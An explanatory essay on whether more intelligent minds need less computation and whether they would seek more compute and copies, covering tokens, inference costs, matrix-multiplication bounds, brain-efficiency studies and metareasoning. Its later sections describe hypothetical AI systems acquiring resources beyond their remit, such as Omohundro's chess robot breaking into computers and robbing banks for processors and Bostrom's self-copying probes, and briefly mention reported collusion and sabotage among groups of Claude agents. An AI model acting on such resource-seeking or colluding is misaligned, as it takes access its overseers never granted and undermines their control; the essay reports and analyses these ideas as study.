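# Do more intelligent minds need more computing power, and would they want many copies of themselves?

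## What the question asks

A brain or a computer program solves a problem by computing, which means going through a series of physical steps that each take time and energy. It is less clear whether a more intelligent mind needs more computation. It may waste fewer steps and so need less, or it may find more things worth thinking about and want more. The question was mostly theoretical until the 2020s, when AI companies began to sell machine thinking by the unit and to run many copies of one trained program at once. How much computation such a system would use, and how many copies of itself it would run if it could choose, now matters for forecasts of AI progress and for the demand for chips.

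"Intelligence" here means the ability to solve hard problems and reach goals. This definition is based on results and leaves open whether a system that meets it is conscious or thinks at all like a person.

### Compute, tokens and copies

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for computing work. Lawmakers tend to count it in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations in training to identify general-purpose models subject to extra obligations. Companies that rent hardware count in chip-hours. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), cites a report that Google pays $900 million a month for 110,000 AI chips, which works out to about $11 per chip-hour. People who use language models mostly count in tokens.

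A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes: a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on China wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may be split into "un", "believe" and "able". The model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how the model uses these weights to answer a question. Software converts the text into a row of tokens, and the model runs that row through its weights, in a long chain of multiplications, to get a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a likely one, adds it to the row and repeats the calculation. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes through the weights. The model produces any reasoning before its answer in the same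 way, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of how much it has thought.

Token count is a poor measure for comparing how much computing different models do, because a bigger model does more work per token. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each weight in use. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights in use would need about 4 × 10^13 operations to write a 200-token answer.

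Developers set the weights during training, when the model learns from large amounts of data, and then freeze them. Running the trained model is called inference. Dror Poleg, in the newsletter *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, compares training to producing a film and inference to streaming it. A training run of 10^25 operations takes as much computation as about 250 billion of the 200-token answers above. But developers pay for training once and for inference every time, so either can cost more in total, depending on how many people use the model and how long it runs for each of them.

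A copy here means one running instance of a model. All copies have the same weights, but each has its own context, which consists of the instructions it has received, the files it has opened, and whatever it has written so far. Two copies start out identical and become different as their contexts do. Nothing in the context changes the weights, so other copies can't use what one copy works out unless it writes the result where they can read it.

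Starting another copy of an AI model takes seconds when its weights are already loaded on a chip, whereas a human expert takes decades to train and can't be duplicated. Patel uses this contrast in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) to argue that a firm could run a million engineers with the skill and judgment of its best one and pay only for the compute they use. He gave the essay's overall picture a 25% chance of being roughly right. A firm that copies a model avoids paying to train it again, but ten busy copies still use about ten times the inference compute of one.

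Several copies of a model, or a mix of different models, become a team when they work on one goal and can exchange messages or files. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 copies that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set to work on a computer-checkable proof of a famous theorem. The team had one lead and 999 helpers, each in its own sealed-off virtual machine. The copies used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. In some of the products that Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) surveys, several copies attempt the same problem in parallel, which also multiplies the compute but involves very little teamwork.

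### Per task, per mind and in total

Someone who asks how much compute intelligence needs could mean any of three things, and switching between them confuses many arguments.

"More computing power" can mean more compute for a fixed task, such as proving a given theorem or repairing a given program. For a language model, this is the number of tokens it writes times the compute per token, plus the compute for reading its input. A model can use fewer tokens but more compute for each. Hallie reports that on routine work, Anthropic's larger models use more tokens than the smaller ones, at a higher price per token, and get the same result. On hard work with many steps, the larger model needs fewer steps and can cost less overall despite the higher price per token. So which of the two needs less compute depends on the task.

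The question also covers the compute needed to train one such mind and then to keep a single copy running. A model can take a huge amount of compute to train and still need little to answer each query.

The total compute a mind would use if it could choose is the compute per task times the number of tasks it takes on, added up over every copy it decides to run. The number of tasks depends on what the mind wants, what it can do, and what computing costs.

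Learning to read shows how the effort per task can fall while the total effort rises. A six-year-old needs perhaps ten minutes to read a page and manages two pages at bedtime, which takes twenty minutes. At fifteen, the same child reads a page in one minute and gets through sixty pages in an evening, which takes an hour. The effort per page has fallen to a tenth, but the total has tripled because the child reads thirty times as many pages. Neither figure includes the years of schooling, which stand in for training here. The total doesn't have to rise. A fifteen-year-old who finds books dull will read only the two pages that school requires and finish in two minutes. Greater skill reduces the effort per page, but the total also depends on how many pages the reader wants to read.

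Anthropic makes a similar distinction in *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, its advice to programmers. It says the same repair can take a few steps or a long search through irrelevant files, but that being efficient with tokens "doesn't mean using fewer of them overall".

### Better, faster or more numerous

A mind can also improve in more than one way, and each way needs a different amount of computing power. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between a mind that does what a human does but faster, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind of higher quality, which can do things that humans in practice can't. In the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace compares these to the ways a baker can be better, which may mean baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

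Faster minds and more minds are easy to confuse because both get more thinking done per hour. Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who works at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. The difference is smaller for jobs that are easy to divide into separate parts.

Speed is also easy to confuse with the amount of compute. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that machine minds could think 10,000 times faster than people. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor steps in a row, which is a generous allowance, transistors could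 do a million spikes' worth of work per second, compared with the neuron's hundred. This is an estimate of how quickly a chain of steps can run, not of how many transistors must work side by side to make up a whole mind, which the supplement doesn't claim to establish.

We can calculate how much computing power ten copies of a mind need, and roughly how much a tenfold speedup needs, but as Grace notes, it isn't obvious what multiplying a mind's quality by ten would mean. Extra thinking doesn't always seem to make up for lower quality. Hallie writes that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5, its strongest model at the time, finished jobs that its smaller models could not complete at any effort setting. In other cases, quality and extra thinking do trade off. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that the same model at low effort often matched or beat earlier models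 at their highest effort. Both claims come from the company that sells the models, though the second hardly encourages customers to buy more tokens.

### When to stop thinking

How much compute a mind would want depends on what the next bit of it achieves. Returns diminish when each further unit of an input adds less than the one before. That covers a lot of ground, from a mild tapering to a near standstill. Logarithmic returns are a particular and rather steep case, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always adds the same fixed gain:

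| Compute (units) | Score (points) | Extra compute for the latest point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 900 |

Every point requires ten times as much compute as the one before it. If the score instead grew with the square root of compute, returns would still diminish, but a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the score by ten.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asserts in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly and suggests that the range of human IQs, about 45 points either side of the average, would correspond to close to a hundredfold difference in effective training compute. That estimate relies on an analogy between AI tests and IQ tests,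 and the IQ scale is itself one that psychologists chose. The logarithm also doesn't determine how much each gain in intelligence is worth, and Altman holds that economic value rises faster than exponentially with each equal step. If each point in the table were worth more than ten times the previous one, the value would grow faster than the cost and there would be no reason to stop at 1,000.

A standard rule is to keep computing as long as the benefit of the next unit of computation outweighs the time and resources it uses, then stop and act. The statistician I. J. Good laid the ground for this rule in 1952. As Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman recount in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), Good distinguished reasoning that obeys the axioms of decision theory whatever the effort (Type I rationality) from behaviour that takes the effort of reasoning into account (Type II).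 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a procedure in 1991. According to the notes on their work at CogSci Summaries, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the action it leads to, minus the loss from the time it takes. The ideal agent carries out whichever available computation has the highest value, and repeats this until every value is negative. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to language models.

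For example, suppose a unit of compute costs $1 and a point of score is worth $100. An agent that can only buy compute in tenfold jumps pays $9 for the first point and $90 for the second, then stops at 100 units because the third point would cost $900. If it could buy single units, it would stop sooner, at about 43 units, because beyond that another dollar of compute brings in less than a dollar. If compute cost ten cents a unit, the agent limited to tenfold jumps would continue to 1,000 units.

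In practice the agent has to guess what a computation will yield before doing it. It also has to look more than one step ahead, because a search for a proof may produce nothing for a hundred steps and then succeed on the next. An agent that took a step only if that step alone seemed worthwhile would never begin. The agent has to weigh the expected benefit against the electricity, the delay, and whatever else the same chips could have been doing.

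### Who disagrees about what

Few people dispute that a more capable mind can do some fixed tasks with less compute. They disagree about how far this goes and what the mind would do with the compute it saves. Altman expects lower prices to bring much more use, and Patel expects smarter models to earn more from each chip and so raise demand for chips. On copies, Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement lists self-copying among the advantages of machine minds. Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks will split into parts that copies can share, though it calls the actual fraction an open problem. Others doubt that more copies alone would achieve much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence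 Explosion?* sets out the further objection that AI researchers must test new ideas with experiments that take compute, so if the supply of compute is fixed, adding more of them makes no difference past a certain point.

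## The view that smarter minds need less computation

People who take this view think of intelligence largely as a way of avoiding calculation. A small example is a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. The task is to cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners, and so has 62 squares, with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A complete chessboard has nearly 13 million domino coverings, so trying out placements on the damaged one takes a lot of work, but a solver who thinks about the colours can stop after a minute. Every domino covers one white square and one black one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. The same argument applies to a board of a million squares and takes no extra work.

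The existence of such shortcuts is uncontroversial. Proponents of this view make the bolder claim that a whole mind at or above human level could run on a modest machine, and that today's AI uses so much compute because its builders haven't found the right method.

### How little hardware might be enough

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) considered what hardware could run an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. He said he didn't know, but gave 75% odds that high-end gaming hardware on sale in January 2023 would be enough. The estimate assumes that somebody knows how to build such a system and has already spent a few years making it efficient. It covers only running the system, but Byrnes has since guessed that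 a single gaming card would be enough to train and run it.

Yudkowsky goes much further and has estimated that a home computer from 1995 could run an AGI, according to the LessWrong post *Is it possible to prevent AGI*. The post's writer thinks one might have to go back to about 1985 to be sure that a home computer couldn't.

The main evidence for estimates like Byrnes's is the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible on little energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a top gaming graphics card of 2022 draws up to 450. Over twenty years of growing up, a brain uses some 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a European household uses in a year, and by then the person can learn physics or run a company.

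But the brain's power use doesn't tell us how many operations it performs. A brain could run on 20 watts because it takes few steps or because each step uses very little energy, and only the first would help someone run a mind on an ordinary chip. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) used the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. Robot vision programs needed about a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. He predicted that cheap machines would reach that level in the 2020s, and he was about right on raw speed.

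Other methods give much higher figures. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take 10^18 operations per second (cited in Grace 2015).

| Machine or estimate | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| Home computer of 1995 | about 10^8 |
| High-end gaming card of 2022 | about 8 × 10^13 |
| Brain, scaled up from the retina (Moravec) | 10^14 |
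| Brain, emulated neuron by neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18 |

Byrnes's answer to the high figure of 10^18, which *Is it possible to prevent AGI* quotes, is that simulating a brain's neurons to get intelligence is like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The simulation works, but it takes vastly more steps than the multiplication. This seems right, and it means that 10^18 is not the minimum. We don't know how much lower the minimum is, because nobody has yet described the computation in the brain that corresponds to the multiplication.

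Byrnes also argues from the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, and only part of that describes the brain. The brain's learning method must therefore have a fairly short description. However, a method with a short description can still take a huge amount of computation to run, just as a two-line program can count to 10^30. Memory is also a difficulty, because the brain has something like 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing each in one byte would fill the memory of about 4,000 gaming cards. Byrnes would have to show that most of those connections are redundant, or that a chip can store what they encode much more compactly.

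The gaming-card estimate is a guess, but the brain makes a figure in that range plausible. The 1995 computer is about a million times slower than Moravec's figure for the brain, so the brain doesn't show that a mind could run on one. The remaining support for that claim is a general argument that evolution produces poor designs and a good engineer could do far better. It is easier to judge how much better on a problem where mathematicians have found both a clever method and the limit on how well any method can do.

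### How far cleverness goes in multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying matrices is one of the most common operations in computing, and it makes up most of the work in running a language model. To multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method matches each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. Each of the n^2 entries in the answer takes n multiplications, so the method takes n^3 in total. For n = 10,000, that is a trillion multiplications.

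For centuries people thought that the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices was the fastest possible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021). In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly tried to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires the eight multiplications used in that method, but found a way to do it with seven. His method takes more additions, but these matter less as the matrices grow.

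Strassen's trick saves one multiplication in eight, and the saving compounds when the trick is repeated. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks and treated as a two-by-two matrix whose entries are themselves matrices. Multiplying two such matrices then takes seven block products instead of eight, and the trick applies again to each of those smaller products. A 10,000-by-10,000 matrix can be halved about 13 times before single numbers are left. Each halving leaves seven eighths of the multiplications, so 13 halvings leave about a sixth. In general, the number of multiplications for n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.81.

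Over more than fifty years, researchers then lowered the exponent to just above 2.371 by August 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25.

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications at n = 10,000, constants aside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1,000 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best known in August 2026 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
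| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |

That is a thousandfold saving over the schoolbook method, with an identical answer.

OpenAI's October proof established that the methods exist but didn't construct them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, did so a few weeks later, and his construction illustrates how insight can reduce computation. He works with polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3z + z^2, because a saving in multiplying them can be converted into one for matrices. Suppose one polynomial A has to be multiplied by many others, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Pass multiplies A by the differences P1 − zP2, P2 − zP3 and so on, instead of by each polynomial separately. When he shifts the results and adds them up, the products in the middle cancel. This leaves the product of A and P1 at one end of the sum and the last product at the other, with a gap between them.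 From these he can recover all the products in turn, and there are more of them than the multiplications he did. The gap also has room for the middle part of another product, which he includes in the sum. In total, c multiplications yield c + 2 results, though the inputs are slightly longer.

Repeating this many times over, much as Strassen repeated his trick, gets the exponent as close as desired to

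(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 the formula gives 2.367, slightly better than the record of August 2026. With c = 100 it gives 2.261. As c grows without limit, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the expression approaches 9/4, or 2.25.

Nobody today can save any work by using this method on a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix. The thousandfold saving comes from comparing exponents, which describe how the work grows but ignore the fixed factor by which a method multiplies it. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", computer scientists' word for a method that is faster only on inputs far larger than anyone has. Even if the fixed factor were as small as a million, the method would overtake the schoolbook one only beyond n = 100 million, where each matrix has 10^16 entries.

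The most relevant result on minimum compute is OpenAI's proof, on 24 November 2026, that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't go below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the theorem also gives a minimum for every size. Any arithmetic method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions it uses. At n = 10,000 that is 500 million. The proof is by contradiction. A method that needed fewer could be used to shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem shows is possible.

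Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices takes almost as little computation as writing down the answer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often told him so with extreme confidence. He writes that he never expected proving any minimum above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field. Anyone who wants the exact product of two arbitrary matrices by arithmetic, including a superintelligence, needs at least n^2.25/2 operations.

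The theorem covers only methods that work by arithmetic, meaning that they add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions as units. A computer can also work directly on the individual bits, and Bill Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that there is no such proof for circuits that do this. He thinks the same limit probably holds for them too.

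A clever mind can also do less computation than the limit by noticing that it doesn't need to compute the product. Suppose it is given a matrix C and asked whether C is the product of the matrices A and B. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds saw that it is enough to multiply B by a column of random numbers, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times the same column. This takes about 3n^2 multiplications, or 300 million at n = 10,000, which is less than the minimum for computing the product. If each random number is drawn from a million possible values, a wrong C passes at most one time in a million. The theorem limits every solution to a given problem, but sometimes an easier problem serves the same purpose. Much of what people call insight is probably finding such a problem, and no theorem limits how much computation that can save.

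Aaronson reports a similar pair of results for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of a million samples, the direct method takes about 10^12 steps. The fast Fourier transform, in use since the 1960s, takes about 20 million. OpenAI's proofs of November 2026 put the true minimum for circuits of the standard kind near 4.5 million, again leaving constants aside. The fast Fourier transform cut the number of steps by a factor of 50,000, and further improvements can cut it by at most roughly another factor of four. Before the proofs, experts couldn't tell whether the remaining savings were large or small.

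### Do cleverer brains work less?

If insight replaces calculation in people too, better thinkers should show less brain activity on the same problem. In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues tested this with positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure sugar use across the brain. Eight volunteers took a hard test of abstract reasoning that involved finding the missing pattern in a grid. Those who scored higher used less sugar. The correlation was as strong as −0.84 in some regions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. The idea that better thinkers need less brain activity became known as the neural efficiency hypothesis.

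With only eight people, a correlation of −0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.3 and −0.97. The researchers also looked at many regions, which makes it easier to find a strong result by luck. In 1992, Haier's group got a related result by following eight volunteers as they practised the computer game Tetris for one to two months. Their scores rose more than sevenfold while sugar use in parts of the cortex fell. That fits the everyday experience that a skill becomes less tiring with practice, though it concerns learning one game and not general intelligence.

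Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed two decades of this research in 2009 and found that the effect depends on difficulty. On easy and moderately hard tasks, more intelligent people tend to show less brain activity, especially in the frontal areas. On very hard tasks, the relation often disappears or reverses, so that more intelligent people show more activity. This may be because less able people give up on problems that abler people still find worth the effort. Neubauer and Fink also found that the effect varies with sex, type of task and amount of practice.

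A much larger 2023 study by Michael Schirner and colleagues points the same way. It used data from the Human Connectome Project, an American programme of brain scans and mental tests, to build personalised computer models of 650 people's brains. Participants with higher intelligence scores were quicker on easy questions but took longer on hard ones. In the simulations, better synchronisation between brain regions delayed decisions until more evidence had come in, while weaker synchronisation led to premature decisions. The time difference could also arise because people who can't solve a problem guess and move on. Either way, the higher scorers spent longer thinking about hard problems, which takes more energy. The brain's total power use usually changes by less than 5% with mental effort, so thinking about a problem for twice as long uses about twice the energy.

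Comparing brain sizes is a rough way to check whether more hardware makes a person smarter. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 in about 13,600 British adults. At a correlation of 0.24, volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. The rest must come from other things, such as how the brain is organised, what the person has learned, and noise in the tests. This suggests that method matters more than hardware, at least within our species. But people's brains typically differ in size by only about a tenth, so we can't infer from these studies what a brain ten times larger would do.

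### Falling compute for a fixed result

AI researchers can measure more directly how much compute better methods save, because they can keep the task fixed and track the compute it needs over the years. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training an image-recognition program to the level of AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The compute needed had halved every 16 months. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from more than 200 language models, dating from 2012 to 2023, that the training compute for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen.

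Prices for running models have fallen even faster. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the cheapest models that reached a given score on several tests. It found that the price fell by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Some of that comes from cheaper chips and tougher competition, so it overstates the fall in compute. One extreme case is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that tests abstract reasoning. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 88% at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at under $12 per puzzle. The price fell nearly 400 times, though developers had strong reasons to work on this test.

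It isn't clear that all this reflects insight in the sense of the domino puzzle. Hans Gundlach and colleagues re-examined the history of language models in 2025, and when they removed individual improvements from small models, the measured gains added up to far less than earlier estimates implied. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the previous design grows with compute, so it saves little when compute is scarce. Any method with a better exponent is likewise most useful to those with the most compute. Strassen's trick, for example, saves an eighth of the multiplications on a two-by-two matrix and five sixths on a large one.

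When a model itself improves, it can do the same task with fewer tokens. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5, at a medium effort setting, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a standard set of software repairs with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort, it beat the older model's score and still used about half as many tokens. Claude Fable 5's results at low effort continued the trend in 2026.

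In September 2025, OpenAI compared its programming model GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5, sorting users' requests by how many tokens they took to separate easy work from hard. GPT-5-Codex used 94% fewer tokens than GPT-5 on the lightest tenth of requests, but spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing on the heaviest tenth. GPT-5.1, released that November, was about twice as fast as its predecessor on the quickest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it designed the models to behave this way. The pattern still closely resembles Neubauer and Fink's finding in people, that better thinkers put less effort into easy problems and more into hard ones.

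Even hard problems can be cheap to solve in absolute terms. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its model Astra had found new results on ten open problems in mathematics, some of which mathematicians had worked on for years. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices, according to the statement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem, which a consultant might charge for an hour.

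### What it costs to find the shortcut

The $200 doesn't include the cost of training Astra. Critics of the low-compute view object to nearly every example in its favour on the same grounds, arguing that the solution seems to need little computation because somebody else has already done the search that led to it.

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a clear case. In the matches that the company published in 2018, it examined about 60,000 positions per second, against 60 million for its opponent Stockfish, and won far more games than it lost. A thousandth of the positions was enough because AlphaZero had a better sense of which moves deserved attention. It had acquired that sense by playing 44 million games against itself on some 5,000 specialised chips. (It also did more calculation per position, so the saving in compute was smaller than the saving in positions.)

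The same objection applies to the brain. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by adulthood, and that all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that produced it performed around 10^41. If designers had to repeat evolution's search, they would need a vast amount of computation to find a design that runs on the brain's 20 watts. Byrnes would reply that engineers don't search blindly and can study the finished brain, and that they have already achieved flight without repeating the evolution of birds. That seems a fair reply to the figure of 10^41, which is an upper estimate for a very wasteful search. But it doesn't show that the search would take little computation, and people have so far spent billions of dollars looking for the brain's method without finding it.

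However, a search has to succeed only once. Strassen's seven multiplications fit on half a page, and programmers have been able to use them since 1969 without repeating his search. Suppose a training run of 10^25 operations produced only a practical method with the full thousandfold saving at n = 10,000. Each product would then save about 10^12 multiplications, so the method would save as much computation as the run used after 10^13 products. A couple of further training runs of the same size contain about that much matrix multiplication. A search that takes this much computation can therefore be well worth it if the method is widely useful, but would be a waste if the method is needed only once.

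The other reply is that every saving in this account applies to a fixed task, such as one board, one pair of matrices or one benchmark score. A thinker with a better method can also use the same amount of computation on a larger task. With 10^12 multiplications, the schoolbook method can handle matrices with 10,000 rows. If the fixed factor were small, a method with exponent 2.25 could handle about 215,000 rows with the same number of multiplications. The thinker may have wanted to solve problems of that size all along.

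## The view that smarter minds want more computation

A thinker with a better method can solve the same problem with less computation or take on a bigger problem. Many writers on AI expect a highly capable mind to take on bigger problems and also seek more hardware, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts an extreme example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, might use up the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs. A proof made with AI in November 2026 did not need such resources, but Minsky's example illustrates an argument that applies to goals in general.

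### From a chess robot to a general claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a talk the following March, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained it with a chess robot. He calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. A capable enough robot will notice that it can change its own software and hardware. It has a strong reason to make any change that improves its thinking, because the change will help in every later game. It also has a reason to get more processors, which allow a deeper search, and money to buy them with. The goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid stealing. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro therefore expects such a robot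 to break into computers and rob banks unless its designers give it goals that rule this out.

By the same reasoning, the robot has a motive to use less computing power per game. It has to find a better search algorithm only once, and the algorithm then helps for as long as the robot runs. Omohundro adds a "resource balance principle", by which the robot should divide its computing power so that a little more would help equally everywhere. If another hour of computing would win more games when spent on openings than on endgames, the robot should move some computing from endgames to openings. So Omohundro expects a smart machine both to use computation sparingly and to acquire more of it.

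Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include clearer thinking, better technology and more resources, and computing power can contribute to all of these. He also argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. So we can't assume that a very intelligent agent would lose interest in resources, as we might expect a wise person to.

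Extra computing power has several uses for an agent like this:

| Use | Example | What limits the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better plans | Finding better ways to use the resources of one planet | The best possible plan |
| Checking | Counting finished products again | The doubt that remains after earlier checks |
| Modelling others | Predicting a rival or detecting a deception | How predictable the others are |
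| More projects at once | Working on a thousand theorems instead of ten | The number of worthwhile projects |

Planning and checking probably reach diminishing returns fairly soon, but additional projects don't necessarily, because the thousandth theorem may be worth as much as the tenth. Running more copies of itself is one way for a mind to take on more projects.

Bostrom argues that even a use of resources with steeply declining returns could justify endless expansion if expansion itself required few enough resources. He imagines an agent that cares only about its home planet but can build a space probe that copies itself. After building one probe, the agent could gradually collect resources from much of the observable universe while contributing very little more of its own. It could use the collected resources for computers that calculate better ways of running the planet, though each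 improvement might be tiny.

### What the theorem proves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into mathematical form. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them. Resources make more actions possible and never do harm. The agent cares about the final state of only some regions. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that yields more resources than it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns more energy than it took to make.

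Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region but could get a cheap lunch there, and the resources would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. The main theorem is that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. This is because a plan that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best plan without its resources, and by assumption the agent has a better one. A further theorem shows that the agent also extracts resources from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

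They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Burning a bit destroys it and gives the agent one unit of energy, which is what it needs to turn a 0 into a 1. If the region it values has four 0s and another region has four bits it doesn't care about, it burns those four bits and turns the four 0s into 1s.

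The theorem applies to resources in general, but it gives the agent no reason to want a computer to think with. The agent in the model always finds the best plan immediately and without using any resources, so faster thinking wouldn't help it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this and suggest that an incentive to acquire computing power may exist only for bounded agents, which have to rely on approximations. Every real mind is bounded, so the incentive is plausible, but its strength depends on how much a bounded mind gains by thinking more.

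### What one more thought is worth

Russell and Wefald's value of computation measures this gain. The formula in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* amounts to

VOC = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost,

where V(b) is the result the agent can expect from the action that looks best given its present beliefs b. The computation changes those beliefs to b′, and E stands for the average over all the ways it might turn out.

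Suppose a chess player thinks that move A wins 60% of the time and move B 50%. A closer look at B has a one-in-five chance of showing that it wins 80% of the time. Otherwise, the estimate for B drops to 42.5%. The player will switch to B only if the estimate rises to 80%, and switching then raises the chance of winning by 20 points. The closer look is therefore worth 4 points on average, minus the value of the clock time it uses. If it could raise the estimate for B to 58% at most, it would be worth nothing, because the player would choose A anyway. Under this rule, a computation that can't change what the agent does has no value, however much the agent learns from it.

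*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that operate computer programs through the screen, and concludes that more computation is not an objective in itself. But working out the value of each computation also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, though a rough estimate can still be better than none.

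*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* tested a rough version by training small language models on school science, arithmetic and logic questions. The training favoured reasoning that made the right answer more likely, and penalised each token. One model then used an average of 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 after similar training without the penalty, and was no less accurate. With the penalty, the models also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones.

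A reasoner that stops when the next computation isn't worth the resources it would use may still use a lot of computing power. As the reasoner gets smarter, it could stop earlier or later.

### When a better mind buys more hardware

Suppose an agent uses C units of hardware, at a price of p each, and gets e units of useful thinking from each one. It then does eC units of useful thinking. A smarter agent has a higher e. This model leaves out a lot, including thoughts that a weaker mind couldn't have however much hardware it used, but it is enough to test the argument.

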